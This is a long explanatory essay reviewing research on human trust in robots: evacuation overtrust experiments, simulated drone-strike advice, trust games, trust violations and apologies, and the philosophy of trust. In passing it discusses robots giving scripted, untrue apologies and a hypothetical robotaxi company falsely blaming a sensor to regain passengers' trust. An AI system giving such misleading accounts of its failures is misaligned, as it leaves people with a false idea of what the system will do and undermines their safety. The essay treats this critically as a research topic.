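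Following the robot may also have been sensible. Gizmodo suggests that participants may have thought the robot was sending them to the best exit, for example because the fire was near the front door. Most said afterwards that the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would program it to lead people astray. The second reason is trust in the robot's designers, which would usually be justified in an ordinary building but is a much worse reason for climbing past a couch into a dark room.

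Participants may have trusted the experimenter more than the robot. A reader commenting on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) suggested that the robot was a proxy for the person who had told participants to follow it. Schneier wanted to know whether people would trust the robot more or less than a man in a hazmat suit or "an obviously panicky student". The experiment had no human guide, so it can't settle this question or support the Monitor's headline that people trust robot rescuers more than humans.

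### Money, survival and crowds

The smoke experiment was one of a series that Wagner and colleagues ran over four years with more than 2,168 people, most of them online. Their model predicts that people will follow a robot only if the expected loss from bad guidance is below the risk they are willing to accept. It therefore predicts that fewer people will follow a robot that has just got lost, because bad guidance from it seems more likely.

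In the online experiments, participants steered through a maze on a screen with a robot's help, then chose whether to use the robot in a second maze. In one version, a slow exit cost them some or all of a $1 bonus. After bad guidance, people said they trusted the robot less, but the share who chose to use it fell by only 30%. Some who no longer trusted it kept using it because they thought it was better than no guidance.

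In another version, participants read that they would survive only if they found the exit in time. They were 15.1% less likely to follow the robot in the first maze, which suggests that people were more careful when a character's life was at stake than when a dollar was. After bad guidance, following fell by 50%, about as much as reported trust did. Wagner and colleagues conclude that researchers can't assume trust works the same way for every kind of loss.

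The model failed in the real building, where people followed the robot whether or not it had got lost. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in danger may make people trust a robot too much, partly because they hand over responsibility to it. That is possible, but the volunteers at Georgia Tech also had a physical robot in front of them and researchers nearby, while the online participants sat at their own computers.

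Other people can also draw evacuees away from a robot. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2020) had 480 people take part in a simulated office evacuation with a 40-second timer. In some versions, one robot led the participant towards an exit, while in others, several stationary robots each pointed the way to the next. Some participants also saw a crowd run in the opposite direction, towards an equally distant exit. The table shows how many followed the robots.

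| Robot guidance | Earlier mistake? | No crowd | Crowd going the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot leads | No | 75% | 45% |
| One robot leads | Yes | 60% | 12% |
| Robots point | No | 27% | 2% |
| Robots point | Yes | 19% | 3% |

When the robots only pointed, at least 87% of participants followed the crowd if there was one. When a robot led the way and had not made a mistake, 45% of people followed it, but fewer than half as many did if it had taken a roundabout route once beforehand. These results are almost the reverse of those from the smoke experiment. Whether people obey an emergency robot depends on the circumstances, and the Georgia Tech volunteers might have behaved differently if they had seen other people leave by the front door.

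A robot that explains itself can persuade some people to follow it instead of the crowd. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that even uninformative explanations made participants more likely to follow the robot. This is worrying because an uninformative explanation gives people no reason to think the robot has chosen the right exit.

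Few experiments with physical robots are available to compare with the simulations. In a 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner knew of only one outside his own group's research, in which the robot persuaded about 12% of evacuees to follow it. His group has since run more. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a physical experiment with nearly 70 people in which a smoke alarm again goes off without warning. The researchers record how fast people move, how close they stay to the robot and how long they take to react to the alarm. These measures could show hesitation that would not appear in a count of followers.

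### Do people follow human guides in the same way?

People sometimes follow other people's bad instructions in real emergencies. Wagner notes that announcements at the World Trade Center in 2001 told evacuees to return to their desks. Some people in the south tower turned back before the second plane hit it.

People can also be passive without any instructions. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of those who were alone reported it. When two actors sat in the room and ignored the smoke, only one participant in ten reported it. The Georgia Tech volunteers had also just filled in a survey when they found smoke, and they saw a robot behaving as if it knew what to do.

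Human guides also seem to do better by leading than by pointing. In an evacuation experiment that Toshio Sugiman and Jyuji Misumi published in 1988, leaders who told one person to come with them got people out faster than leaders who shouted and gestured towards the exit. Nayyar and Wagner found a similar difference with robots, which suggests that people follow a guide partly for reasons that do not depend on whether the guide is human.

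None of these experiments gives a person and a robot the same job in the same emergency. *Task-irrelevant human and robot head movements bias gaze in humans* comes close, because participants follow either a human or a robot avatar through virtual corridors and the two avatars behave almost identically. But it examines where participants look, and nothing threatens them.

A better experiment would repeat the smoke test with three guides: the robot, a person in uniform and a person in ordinary clothes. All three would make the same mistakes on the way to the conference room. The experiment would also need more people. If 13 out of 13 people followed a faulty robot and 10 out of 13 followed a faulty person, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers would need roughly 75 people for each guide to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 95% followed one guide and 80%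 followed another.

### Taking a robot's word about danger

Robots may also warn of threats that people can't check for themselves. In *Trust in the Danger Zone* (2022), Lin, Panganiban and colleagues paired 118 people with a simulated robot that checked a city route ahead of a motorcade. At each of 24 scenes, the robot reported whether it had found a threat. Some scenes contained signs of danger, such as broken windows, and others looked safe.

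Participants trusted the robot's report more when it matched the signs of danger around them. Lin and colleagues see this as consistent with Bayesian reasoning, which combines new evidence with how likely something was beforehand. Suppose that a robot detects 90% of threats and raises a false alarm at 10% of safe places. If 30% of places on a street contain a threat, the chance that an alarm is real is

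$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 79\%$$

On a street where only 2% of places contain a threat, the same calculation gives about 16%. So someone with calibrated trust should believe the same robot more on one street than on the other. But broken windows may be a poor guide to where the threats are, and a person who relies on them too much will ignore a correct warning in a pleasant neighbourhood.

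Half the participants read that the robot used physical evidence, such as sensor readings of weapons, and half read that it used psychological evidence, such as facial expressions. People's general attitudes to robots predicted their trust in it better when the evidence was psychological. Participants may have been unsure what a robot could tell from a face, and so relied on what they already thought of robots.

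People were much less discerning in a study of simulated drone strikes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a series of eight aerial images, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but its agreement was in fact random. Participants never learned whether they had been right.

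| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Reversed the decision about whether to kill | 62% | 67% |

Someone who is right 72% of the time should change her answer only if she expects her adviser to be right more often. This robot was right half the time, but participants had no results to judge it by, and those in the online experiment rated its skill at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Deferring to it made sense given those beliefs, but they were mistaken to assume, without evidence, that the robot was good at the task.

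A humanlike appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized physical robot had no more influence than a projected one. Online, participants changed their answers in 68% of disagreements with a talkative humanoid and 65% with a plain machine that displayed its answers as text. People who thought the robot was more intelligent deferred to it more, so they were probably not just being obedient.

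Participants seem to have taken the task seriously. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. The experiment shows how readily people accept a robot's judgement when they are unsure of their own, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if they were at risk themselves, because the imaginary victims were other people. It also had no human adviser, and participants might have deferred just as much to a stranger who sounded competent.

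### Touch, grip and sweat

How people move may show how safe they feel with a robot. In *Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2025), Rahman studied people handing objects to a small robot arm when their trust in it was high, moderate or low. With lower trust, people moved their hands more slowly, gripped the object harder and held their arm at a wider angle to the robot's, as if bracing for a bump. Rahman cites earlier research in which people who were unsure of a human partner also adjusted their posture to soften a possible collision. This is one of the few cases where people seem to protect themselves from a robot in the same way as from a person.

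These signs would be useful in a factory, where a worker might say she trusts a robot while gripping a part as if the robot were about to hit her. But a firm grip can also mean the part is heavy or slippery, so the robot would need to compare her grip with how she normally holds that part.

*SRL Proxemics* (2026) studied people wearing robotic limbs and measured their skin conductance, which rises when people sweat under stress. People felt most at risk when a limb first moved into the space close to them, and less so while it was doing its task. They found a highly autonomous mode less safe and less trustworthy than the alternatives, although they rated it as slightly more intelligent. In the drone experiment, by contrast, people who thought the robot was intelligent relied on it more. When a machine moves next to their own bodies, people seem to care more about whether they can predict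 and control it.

Touch can also make people bolder. In *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (Ren and Belpaeme, 2024), 38 people played a game in which they earned more money the further they inflated a balloon but lost the money if it burst. A 56-centimetre humanoid robot encouraged them to keep pumping. In some rounds it also invited them to shake its hand, give it a high five or touch its head, and in others they held it on their laps.

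Participants took more risks when they touched the robot. Gentle touch also made them more comfortable and less stressed, but holding the robot did not. In a second study, 36 people touched a plastic box with a similar surface. This had no effect, so Ren and Belpaeme conclude that the effect of touch was social. The robot's handshake gave participants no information about when a balloon would burst. If a friendly touch has the same effect where people can get hurt, it could lead to overtrust. But losing the price of a balloon matters much less than an injury, so people may be harder to encourage when they could be hurt.

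### Simulated danger and hidden operators

Ethics boards limit how much danger researchers can expose people to, so most of these studies rely on pretence. Wagner argues that researchers can't assume laboratory results will hold in a real emergency, when people may be tense, confused and inattentive.

Even without much danger, people may judge a physical robot differently from a virtual one. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) compared virtual and real-world versions of the same task. People in the real-world version based their trust on watching the robots, which one participant described as "in the room, physically". They also talked about physical strain and not reaching some rooms in time. In the virtual version, people based their trust on whether the robots' alerts were reliable, and expressed that trust more confidently.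 Virtual experiments may therefore overstate how confident people would be next to a real robot.

One response is to make the simulation more frightening. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a 2023 virtual reality test in which a robot shows the participant around a university building and gets lost twice. Gunfire then breaks out. The robot recommends hiding instead of leaving by a nearby exit, and later tries to lead the participant towards the gunman. The researchers are adding a suit that gives small electric shocks so that simulated injuries cause real pain.

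This design also addresses some doubts about the smoke experiment. Before the shooting, the robot reminds participants that they can go anywhere and use any exit, so they shouldn't think the experiment requires them to follow it. In a comparison condition, the robot switches off when the emergency begins, which shows what people do without its advice. However, like the smoke experiment, this one has no human guide.

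At Georgia Tech, a hidden researcher controlled the robot. Roboticists call this a Wizard of Oz experiment. This method lets them study how people respond to robots that nobody can build yet. As of 2021, Wagner knew of no robot outside simulations that could lead evacuees to an exit by itself.

A hidden operator makes the results harder to apply to autonomous robots. The operator can steer smoothly round an obstacle or wait for someone who has fallen behind, which may make the robot seem more capable than it would be under its own software. Participants who suspected that someone was steering may have been trusting that person to know where the fire was. Researchers could check this by asking participants afterwards who they thought was in control.

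### Overtrust and obedience

Holbrook and colleagues describe overtrust as underestimating how likely a robot's recommendation is to be wrong, how much harm would follow if it were, or both. In the drone experiment, participants overestimated how often the robot was right. The volunteers who saw the smoke but didn't feel in danger may have underestimated the harm, although they were correct that the fire wasn't real.

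People who seem to trust a robot too much may be taking a reasonable risk. In an experiment that Wagner and colleagues discuss, a robot waited outside a locked university dormitory and asked people to let it in. Fifteen people recognised that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. They may have been careless, or they may have judged the chance correctly and decided it was too small to worry about, since hardly any delivery robots carry bombs. Calibrated trust depends on the chance of failure and doesn't require people to refuse every robot that could hurt them. Whether to open the door also depends on how many people a bomb would kill.

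People can obey a robot without trusting it. Some people in the maze followed a robot they distrusted because they had no other help. Others may follow because they haven't noticed another exit, because they think the experimenter wants them to, or because they don't believe there is a fire. To show that someone trusts a robot, researchers need to establish that she knew of an alternative, believed the danger was real, and expected the robot to lead her to safety.

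For fire safety, the reason someone follows a faulty robot matters less, because a person who follows it out of politeness ends up in the same dark room as one who trusts it. But the remedy depends on the reason. A better record of the robot's failures would help someone who overestimates its ability, while someone who never saw the exit sign needs a brighter sign or a robot that points out both exits.

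According to The Christian Science Monitor, only a mistake during the emergency itself stopped any of the Georgia Tech volunteers from following the robot. The researchers concluded that such robots must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning. Penn State's *CAREER* project on preventing overtrust in emergencies is trying to build evacuation robots that help people judge how far to trust them. However, a robot can only warn people about faults it detects, so one with the wrong map may direct them to a blocked exit without warning.

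*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) is more cautious. It cites overtrust as one reason to stop using robots as guides, and proposes that robots in a building keep out of the way of people who are escaping. This would prevent a robot from leading anyone into danger, but it would not help someone who can't find the way out through the smoke.

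## Do people trust robots as much as people, and forgive them as readily?

Evacuation experiments show that people will follow a robot, but not whether they would follow a human guide as readily. To compare trust in the two, researchers have to give a person and a robot the same job. To compare forgiveness, they also have to make both fail in the same way. It would be unethical to stage such failures with a climbing rope, so most researchers have used money games, toy blocks or simulated missions.

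### Trust before anything goes wrong

*Trust in Humans and Robots* (Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, 2018; published as a journal article in 2020) reports an experiment in which 387 people played a version of the trust game. An investor received $10 and could send some or all of it to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. In one condition the trustee was another participant. In another it was a "robot", which was only a computer program with no body. A third condition used the same program, but the money it kept went to a second participant, who made no decisions.

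If an investor sent $6, for example, the program picked at random from the amounts that human trustees had returned after receiving $6. Investors knew this, so they had good reason to expect similar returns in every version.

On average, investors risked almost the same amount with a person ($6.01), the robot acting alone ($6.11), and the robot that earned money for someone else ($6.18). They seemed slightly more likely to send nothing or everything to a person (13% and 32%) than to the robot acting alone (7% and 24%), but these differences could easily be due to chance.

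Their feelings about the outcome differed more. The more money investors lost, the angrier they were, but this link was stronger when a person had made the decision. The correlation was 0.60 with a person, 0.28 with the robot acting alone and 0.42 with the robot that earned money for someone else. Gratitude for a good return showed a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.70, 0.42 and 0.28. Investors who sent little felt guilty if this left another participant worse off, but not if only the robot missed out.

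This experiment shows that people will risk about as much on a robot as on a person when they know the robot behaves as people do, which they rarely know outside the laboratory. It does not show that people think robots are as reliable as people. In another money game, Wu, Linder and colleagues (2016) found that people cooperated with humans and robots at similar rates but grew to trust the robots more completely.

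### Choosing a partner for the job

*We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020) reviewed more than 110 experiments on how people interact with machines and noted that the findings seemed inconsistent. One likely reason is that people prefer to work with humans on some tasks and machines on others.

Danger can make people prefer a robot. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021), a report for the US Air Force, describes a 2019 study by Sanders and colleagues in which people were more likely to choose a robot when the job was bomb disposal. Participants said that being human made a person less suited to the work.

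That choice is mainly about who should face the danger. If the bomb goes off, it destroys a machine instead of killing a soldier, so it helps that the robot can't suffer. An airline passenger, by contrast, would be in the crash herself. In Rice and colleagues' survey, people preferred a pilot in the cockpit to either a computer or a pilot on the ground. Someone could sensibly want a robot to defuse the bomb and a person to fly the plane, so there may be no general preference for either.

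In a 2007 review, Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann argued that people expect automation to work almost perfectly and are therefore more critical of its errors than of a person's. Psychologists call this expectation the *perfect automation schema*. A 2016 experiment by Ewart de Visser and colleagues supports the idea. Participants guessed the next number in a pattern with advice from a computer, an animated character or a person. They trusted the computer most at first, but their trust in it fell fastest when the advice got worse.

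Alarcon objects that the evidence behind Madhavan and Wiegmann's account is mostly about how well machines perform, with little about whether people think a machine has good aims. The same problem affects later reviews. A 2020 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues again found that a robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust in it, whereas a 2007 meta-analysis of trust between people found that ability, benevolence and integrity had similar effects. People may care more about skill when deciding whether to trust a robot, or researchers may have studied robots' skill more than their other qualities.

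### Betrayal aversion

Losing money because someone cheated can feel worse than losing the same amount through bad luck. *Betrayal aversion* is the extra reluctance to take a risk when another person's choice could cause the loss. In 2004 the economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser found that people wanted better odds to gamble on a stranger's decision than to gamble on chance, with the same payoffs. If people think a robot can't betray them, they should be more willing to rely on it than on an equally reliable person.

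Two versions of Schniter and colleagues' experiment come close to testing for betrayal aversion, though they were not designed to. In one, a person decided how much to return to the investor and kept the rest. In the other, a robot decided and a person received the rest. In both, the investor could expect similar returns and could benefit another participant, but that participant could choose to let her down only in the first. If investors were averse to betrayal, they should have invested more in the robot. They invested 17 cents more, with a margin of error of about a dollar either way, so the experiment gives no sign of betrayal aversion but could have missed a modest effect.

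Fewer people took the risk when Dunning and colleagues let a coin decide whether a stranger returned the money, which is the opposite of what betrayal aversion predicts. Respect for a stranger may make people more willing to take the risk and fear of betrayal less willing, and which is stronger could depend on the game.

People may even feel betrayed by objects. In 2003 Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between safety devices such as airbags. Most rejected a device with a tiny chance of causing the harm it was meant to prevent, even though the alternative left them in more danger overall. An airbag has no intentions, so people seem to react this way because they rely on it for protection. Climbers would also rely on a robot holding their rope, so a few reports of robots dropping climbers might put people off using robots, even if human partners dropped climbers more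 often.

### Three ways to let someone down

A trustee can fail in ability, benevolence or integrity. If the climber's partner tries to brake and fumbles, he has failed in ability. If he brakes late because he was putting on his gloves, he has failed in benevolence, because he put his own comfort ahead of her safety. If he promised to check her knot and didn't bother, he has failed in integrity. She might hit the ground in all three cases, but she would learn something different about him from each.

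Gene Alarcon's group at the US Air Force Research Laboratory compares these failures in a computer game. The participant lends money to a partner, who collects boxes in a virtual maze and repays the loan from the earnings. The partner appears to be either a person or a small humanoid robot, but the researchers recorded its moves beforehand. It plays well and keeps its promises for two rounds, then repays only half the loan in each of the next two.

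The participant loses the same share of her loan whichever way the partner fails, but for different reasons:

- *Ability*: the partner bumps into buildings and wanders into areas with no boxes.
- *Benevolence*: it mostly collects red boxes, which earn money only for itself.
- *Integrity*: it collects as many boxes as before but keeps most of the money it had promised to share.

The group's results are mixed. *Exploring the differential effects of trust violations in human-human and human-robot interactions* (2021) reports no significant difference between human and robot partners in an earlier version of the game, in which the partner returned less than it had promised.

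In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues then tested all three failures on 44 people. Participants rated the human and the robot much the same, but after the failure they lent more money to the robot than to the human. The partial eta squared was 0.12, meaning that this effect accounted for 12% of the variation that other effects in the analysis left unexplained. When the partner kept the money, people also rated the robot's integrity higher than the human's, though not significantly. Alarcon and colleagues suggest that participants may not have thought the robot could betray them. They also point out that the robot was on a desk near the participant, moving and talking, while the human partner was in another room.

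An in-person study that Alarcon describes in the Air Force report found a different pattern. The robot's overall trustworthiness fell more than the human's after failures of ability and benevolence, and by about the same amount after failures of integrity. People still risked similar amounts of money with both. *Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions* (Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that ratings of all three qualities differed between the partners, but people's behavior did not. The 44-person study was an early report from a sample that the group was still enlarging, so the two results may not be independent.

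When the group moved the game online, the human's overall trustworthiness fell more than the robot's. This result doesn't fit the conclusion in the Air Force report's summary that people are biased against robots.

### A mistake with building blocks

Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, also found that a human partner lost more trust than a robot. Forty people aged 18 to 27 built figures out of blocks, half with a human partner and half with a humanoid robot called Navel. The partner described a figure that the participant could not see. In the second of three rounds, the partner gave a wrong instruction and left out a block. Before the third round, the partner apologised, explained the mistake and promised to be more careful, then gave correct instructions.

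This table shows participants' average ratings after each round.

| Rating | Partner | Correct round | Mistake | Apology and correct round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | Human | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 |
| | Robot | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |
| Competence | Human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| | Robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Benevolence | Human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| | Robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Willingness to rely | Human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
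| | Robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

In Guo's statistical model, overall trust fell by an estimated 1.29 points for the human and 0.34 points for the robot, a drop small enough that trust in the robot may not have fallen at all. Trust in the robot ended about 0.48 points higher than it began, and trust in the human about 0.18 points lower. According to the thesis's abstract, only trust in the robot recovered to its initial level, but the shortfall for the human is too uncertain to rely on.

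Overall trust is the average of the other three ratings, and nearly all the difference came from two of them. People's willingness to rely on the robot was already fairly low and fell only slightly, while its benevolence rating rose by more than a point. The third rating, competence, fell by about two points for the human and 1.8 for the robot, so people judged the mistake itself almost equally harshly.

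The robot may have seemed kinder after its mistake because it admitted to misreading the figure before participants filled in the second questionnaire. One participant liked the way the robot "wanted to shoulder the blame". People may take this for granted in a human partner but be pleasantly surprised by it in a robot. If so, the ratings after the mistake partly reflect an attempt to repair trust.

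The human partner may also have had an advantage at the start. Guo recruited participants through personal networks, and friends or Guo's sister played the human partner. The thesis describes efforts to avoid pairing people who knew each other, but participants may still have felt more readily that the human partner cared about them.

### Why the results conflict

Guo thinks the human lost more trust because people trusted the human more to begin with. Other results fit this explanation. In Guo's study, the two partners' competence ratings started almost equal and fell by almost the same amount. In de Visser and colleagues' number game, people trusted the computer more at first, and their trust in it fell faster. But a low starting level can only limit how far trust falls, so it does not explain why the robot's benevolence rating rose.

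The type of failure alone can't explain the conflict. The partner failed in ability both in Guo's block task and in one version of the maze game, yet people lost more trust in the human in the block task and more in the robot in the in-person maze study. The type of failure may still explain some differences within the maze game. Alarcon suggests that people's assumptions about machines affect their judgement only when they can see why something went wrong. When the partner simply kept the money, people had little information about why, and they judged the robot and the human alike.

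High expectations of machines would make people harsher on a robot only if they expected more of it than of a person. Guo's participants did not seem to expect more, since they rated the robot's competence at 6.19 after the first round and the human's at 6.32. Several complained that the robot was slow or did not hear them properly, so they had little reason to think it perfect. In the online maze study, people who tended to see automation in all-or-nothing terms rated the robot as less benevolent after it failed. The perfect automation schema may therefore describe some people better than others.

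The robot's physical presence alone does not seem to explain which partner loses more trust. In the maze game, the robot lost more trust than the human when people played in person, and the human lost more when they played online. But in Guo's study, the human lost more even though the robot was in the room with participants. The human's location may also matter, since Guo's human partner was in the room too, unlike the one in the 44-person maze study.

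The partner's admission of fault probably better explains why Guo's result differs from that of the in-person maze study. Guo's partner admitted fault before people gave their ratings, while the maze game had no such admission. Researchers could test this by having the human and the robot admit fault in only half of the sessions.

### What apologies and explanations achieve

Researchers usually study four ways to repair trust: apologizing, explaining the cause, promising what will happen next time, and denying blame. The partner in Guo's experiment apologized, gave an explanation and made a promise, then did the next round correctly. Trust recovered, but the experiment can't show which of these worked, or whether the correct round alone would have been enough.

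Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested the four strategies separately in a 2023 experiment. People sorted boxes in a virtual warehouse with a robot that made three mistakes and used one of the strategies to repair trust. No strategy fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after repeated mistakes. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials did worst.

Denials may be more useful after other kinds of failure. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) cites some studies in which denials repaired trust better after failures of integrity and apologies did so after failures of ability, and another study that found the reverse. A denial that repairs trust helps the trustor only if it is true.

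Kox and colleagues' own experiment is closer to physical danger. They had 44 students walk through a simulated war zone behind either a human soldier or a four-legged robot that was supposed to detect explosives. Each student completed two missions with the same type of guide, and on each there was an explosion a few metres ahead. After one explosion, the guide said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. After the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

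The table shows their average ratings of the guide out of 5.

| Rating | Explanation | Before explosion | After explosion | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the guide blamed its sensor, students rated its benevolence and integrity almost as highly as they had at the start. After it admitted to choosing the risky route, their ratings of its benevolence fell further. Students judged the human and the robot the same way, although Kox and colleagues had expected a difference. Earlier research suggested that people judge humans more by their intentions and machines more by their results. In one study of a runaway trolley, for example, people blamed a human for diverting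 it so that fewer people died, but blamed a robot for not diverting it.

The simulation may have hidden a real difference between the guides. Both were characters on a screen, and students rated the human guide only slightly more humanlike than the robot (2.7 versus 2.2 out of 5). Kox and colleagues suggest that a robot's having nothing to lose might matter more if people were working with a physical robot and a real soldier.

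Every mission included an explanation, so some of the recovery may just be due to the time that passed after the explosion. But time can't account for the very different effects the two explanations had on benevolence.

These results are a little worrying for safety. The guide's ability rating rose from 2.4 to 3.0 after it said its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive, even though the sensor was no stronger than before. Some students seem to have treated the sensor as separate from the guide, even when the guide was a robot and the sensor was part of it. But anyone walking behind that robot depends on its sensor as well as its software.

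The explanation that repaired trust best would also be the most convenient for a company to give. Suppose a robotaxi brakes late because the company that owns it has set it to keep journeys short. Passengers will probably forgive the late braking more easily if the company blames a sensor than if it admits that it put short journeys first, but they will then have a false idea of what the car is likely to do next.

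### Can a robot's apology mean anything?

When a climber's partner apologises for letting the rope slip, he accepts the blame, shows that he feels bad and implies that he will do better. Guo's robot similarly said that it "got distracted by the reference picture from the next round" and would be more careful. But it had not been distracted. Guo had scripted the mistake, and the experimenter controlled the robot's speech during the apology. The next round went well because its script was correct. The study's human partner was also acting, but a person who had really made the mistake could have meant those words.

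An apology is useful to the climber if it tells her whether the same thing will happen again. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that her partner has changed his habits after letting the rope slip. If 90% of people who have changed would apologise, but only 45% of people who haven't, his apology should raise her estimate to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.45} \approx 46\%$$

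If a robot apologises after every mistake, whether or not anyone has fixed the fault, both percentages are 100%, so her estimate should stay at 30%, however sincere the robot sounds. A robot might instead announce a repair only after its new software passes a test that 90% of working repairs pass, but only 1% of failed ones. That announcement should raise her estimate to about 97%, even if the robot expresses no regret.

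A robot can sometimes change its behaviour without retraining. Its designers could have it respond to a slip by taking in the rope sooner, allowing only short climbs or refusing to belay until a technician has inspected the brake. An apology that accurately reported one of these changes would give the climber information to act on. If only retraining can correct the fault, the robot can't honestly promise to be more careful, because its engineers decide whether and when to retrain it.

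Even an accurate report doesn't express remorse. The partner's remorse suggests he cares what happens to the climber, so she can expect him to be more careful in situations they haven't discussed. A software update that corrects how the robot handles icy ropes gives her no reason to think it will handle muddy ones better. The engineers may feel remorse and look for related faults, so an apology from them could mean more than one from the robot, especially if they explain what failed and how they tested the repair.

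### From blocks and money to bodily danger

Guo's participants risked a badly built toy, and the players in the maze game risked money the researchers had given them. People might not forgive as quickly if they could be injured. In Wagner and colleagues' maze experiments, bad guidance discouraged more people from using a robot when a character's survival was at stake than when a small bonus was at stake.

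The findings about why people lose trust seem more likely to carry over to real danger than the findings about how much or how quickly trust changes. Someone who has been injured will probably still distinguish between a partner who tried and failed and one who chose to take the risk. Kox and colleagues also found this distinction with a simulated explosion.

Questionnaire ratings are too coarse to determine whether a climber should use the rope again. At the stakes in Coleman's bet, she should climb with a partner who is 99.5% reliable but not with one who is 98.5% reliable. She could get hurt because of that difference, but it might not change her answer on a rating scale.

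One good round is also very little evidence that a partner is safe again. A partner who drops someone after 300 clean catches, only just enough to justify trusting him, needs roughly 170 more before his record is as good as it was. The same is true of a robot whose software hasn't changed. Guo's participants regained most of their trust after an apology and a single correct figure. That is reasonable when the task involves toy blocks, but far too quick when someone's safety depends on a partner holding a rope.

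Schniter and colleagues suggest that people might stay longer with an unreliable robot than with an unreliable person because the robot makes them less angry. This is consistent with the maze game, in which the 44 participants lent more to the robot than to the human after both had let them down. Staying with an unreliable partner can be sensible when the loss is a few dollars and the partner may improve. But a climber who is angry with a careless human partner has a strong reason to find another one, and she may feel less urge to replace a robot that has just let the rope slip.

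## Can a robot be trusted, or only relied on?

A climber whose partner lets the rope slip because he was looking at his phone will think he has wronged her, but she would not think that of a rope that frayed. Many philosophers use this difference to distinguish trust from reliance. They say that people can rely on objects but can trust only someone who can wrong them. If they are right, nobody can trust a robot, no matter how many falls it has caught.

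### Disappointment and betrayal

Much of the modern debate goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 philosophical essay *Trust and Antitrust*. One of its examples is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, the neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them or even let them down, because they were counting on his habits and he owed them nothing.

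Baier holds that trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, but people also depend on each other in ways that don't involve goodwill. After someone poisons food in a local shop, people may have no choice but to keep shopping there. They no longer trust the other customers, but they can rely on fear of the new security guards to deter those customers from poisoning the food.

Baier's distinction between disappointment and betrayal is about what an injured climber can complain of, not how bad she feels. If her rope snaps because of a hidden flaw, she has had terrible luck, but if she falls because her partner let go to answer his phone, she can say that he should have cared more about her than about the call.

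Goodwill may be the wrong thing to look for, though. The philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. Katherine Hawley suggested that trusting someone means believing he has made a commitment and relying on him to keep it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains this with Hawley's example of a friend who brings lunch. Going hungry one day is only a disappointment if the friend has promised nothing, but if the friends had planned the meal together, it is reasonable to feel betrayed and expect an apology.

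Hawley's account suits safety better than Baier's, because a surgeon who feels nothing for a patient has still taken on a commitment to her. It also makes the question about robots more precise, since we can ask whether a robot can commit itself. The robot in Cominelli and colleagues' experiment told people "You have my word", but its promise had no effect on its software's later choices. Engineers could make a promise control what a robot does, but the robot might still not understand that it owed anyone anything.

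### Who is the judge?

In 1988, the philosopher Lars Hertzberg distinguished more sharply between relying on a person and trusting him. Someone who relies on another person assesses him from the evidence and remains the judge of what he does, but trusting him means giving up that role. In a passage that Wacquez and colleagues quote, Hertzberg wrote, "I let him be the judge of my actions".

Hertzberg's later essay *On Being Trusted* considers trust from the point of view of the person trusted, using a scene from Luis Buñuel's 1950 film *Los olvidados*. The head of a reform school sends Pedro, a boy from a street gang, on an errand with a 50-peso note. Another gang member steals the money, and Pedro is too ashamed to go back. Pedro might have pocketed the note without hesitation if the head had merely left it on a desk, but being trusted with it gave him a reason to protect it.

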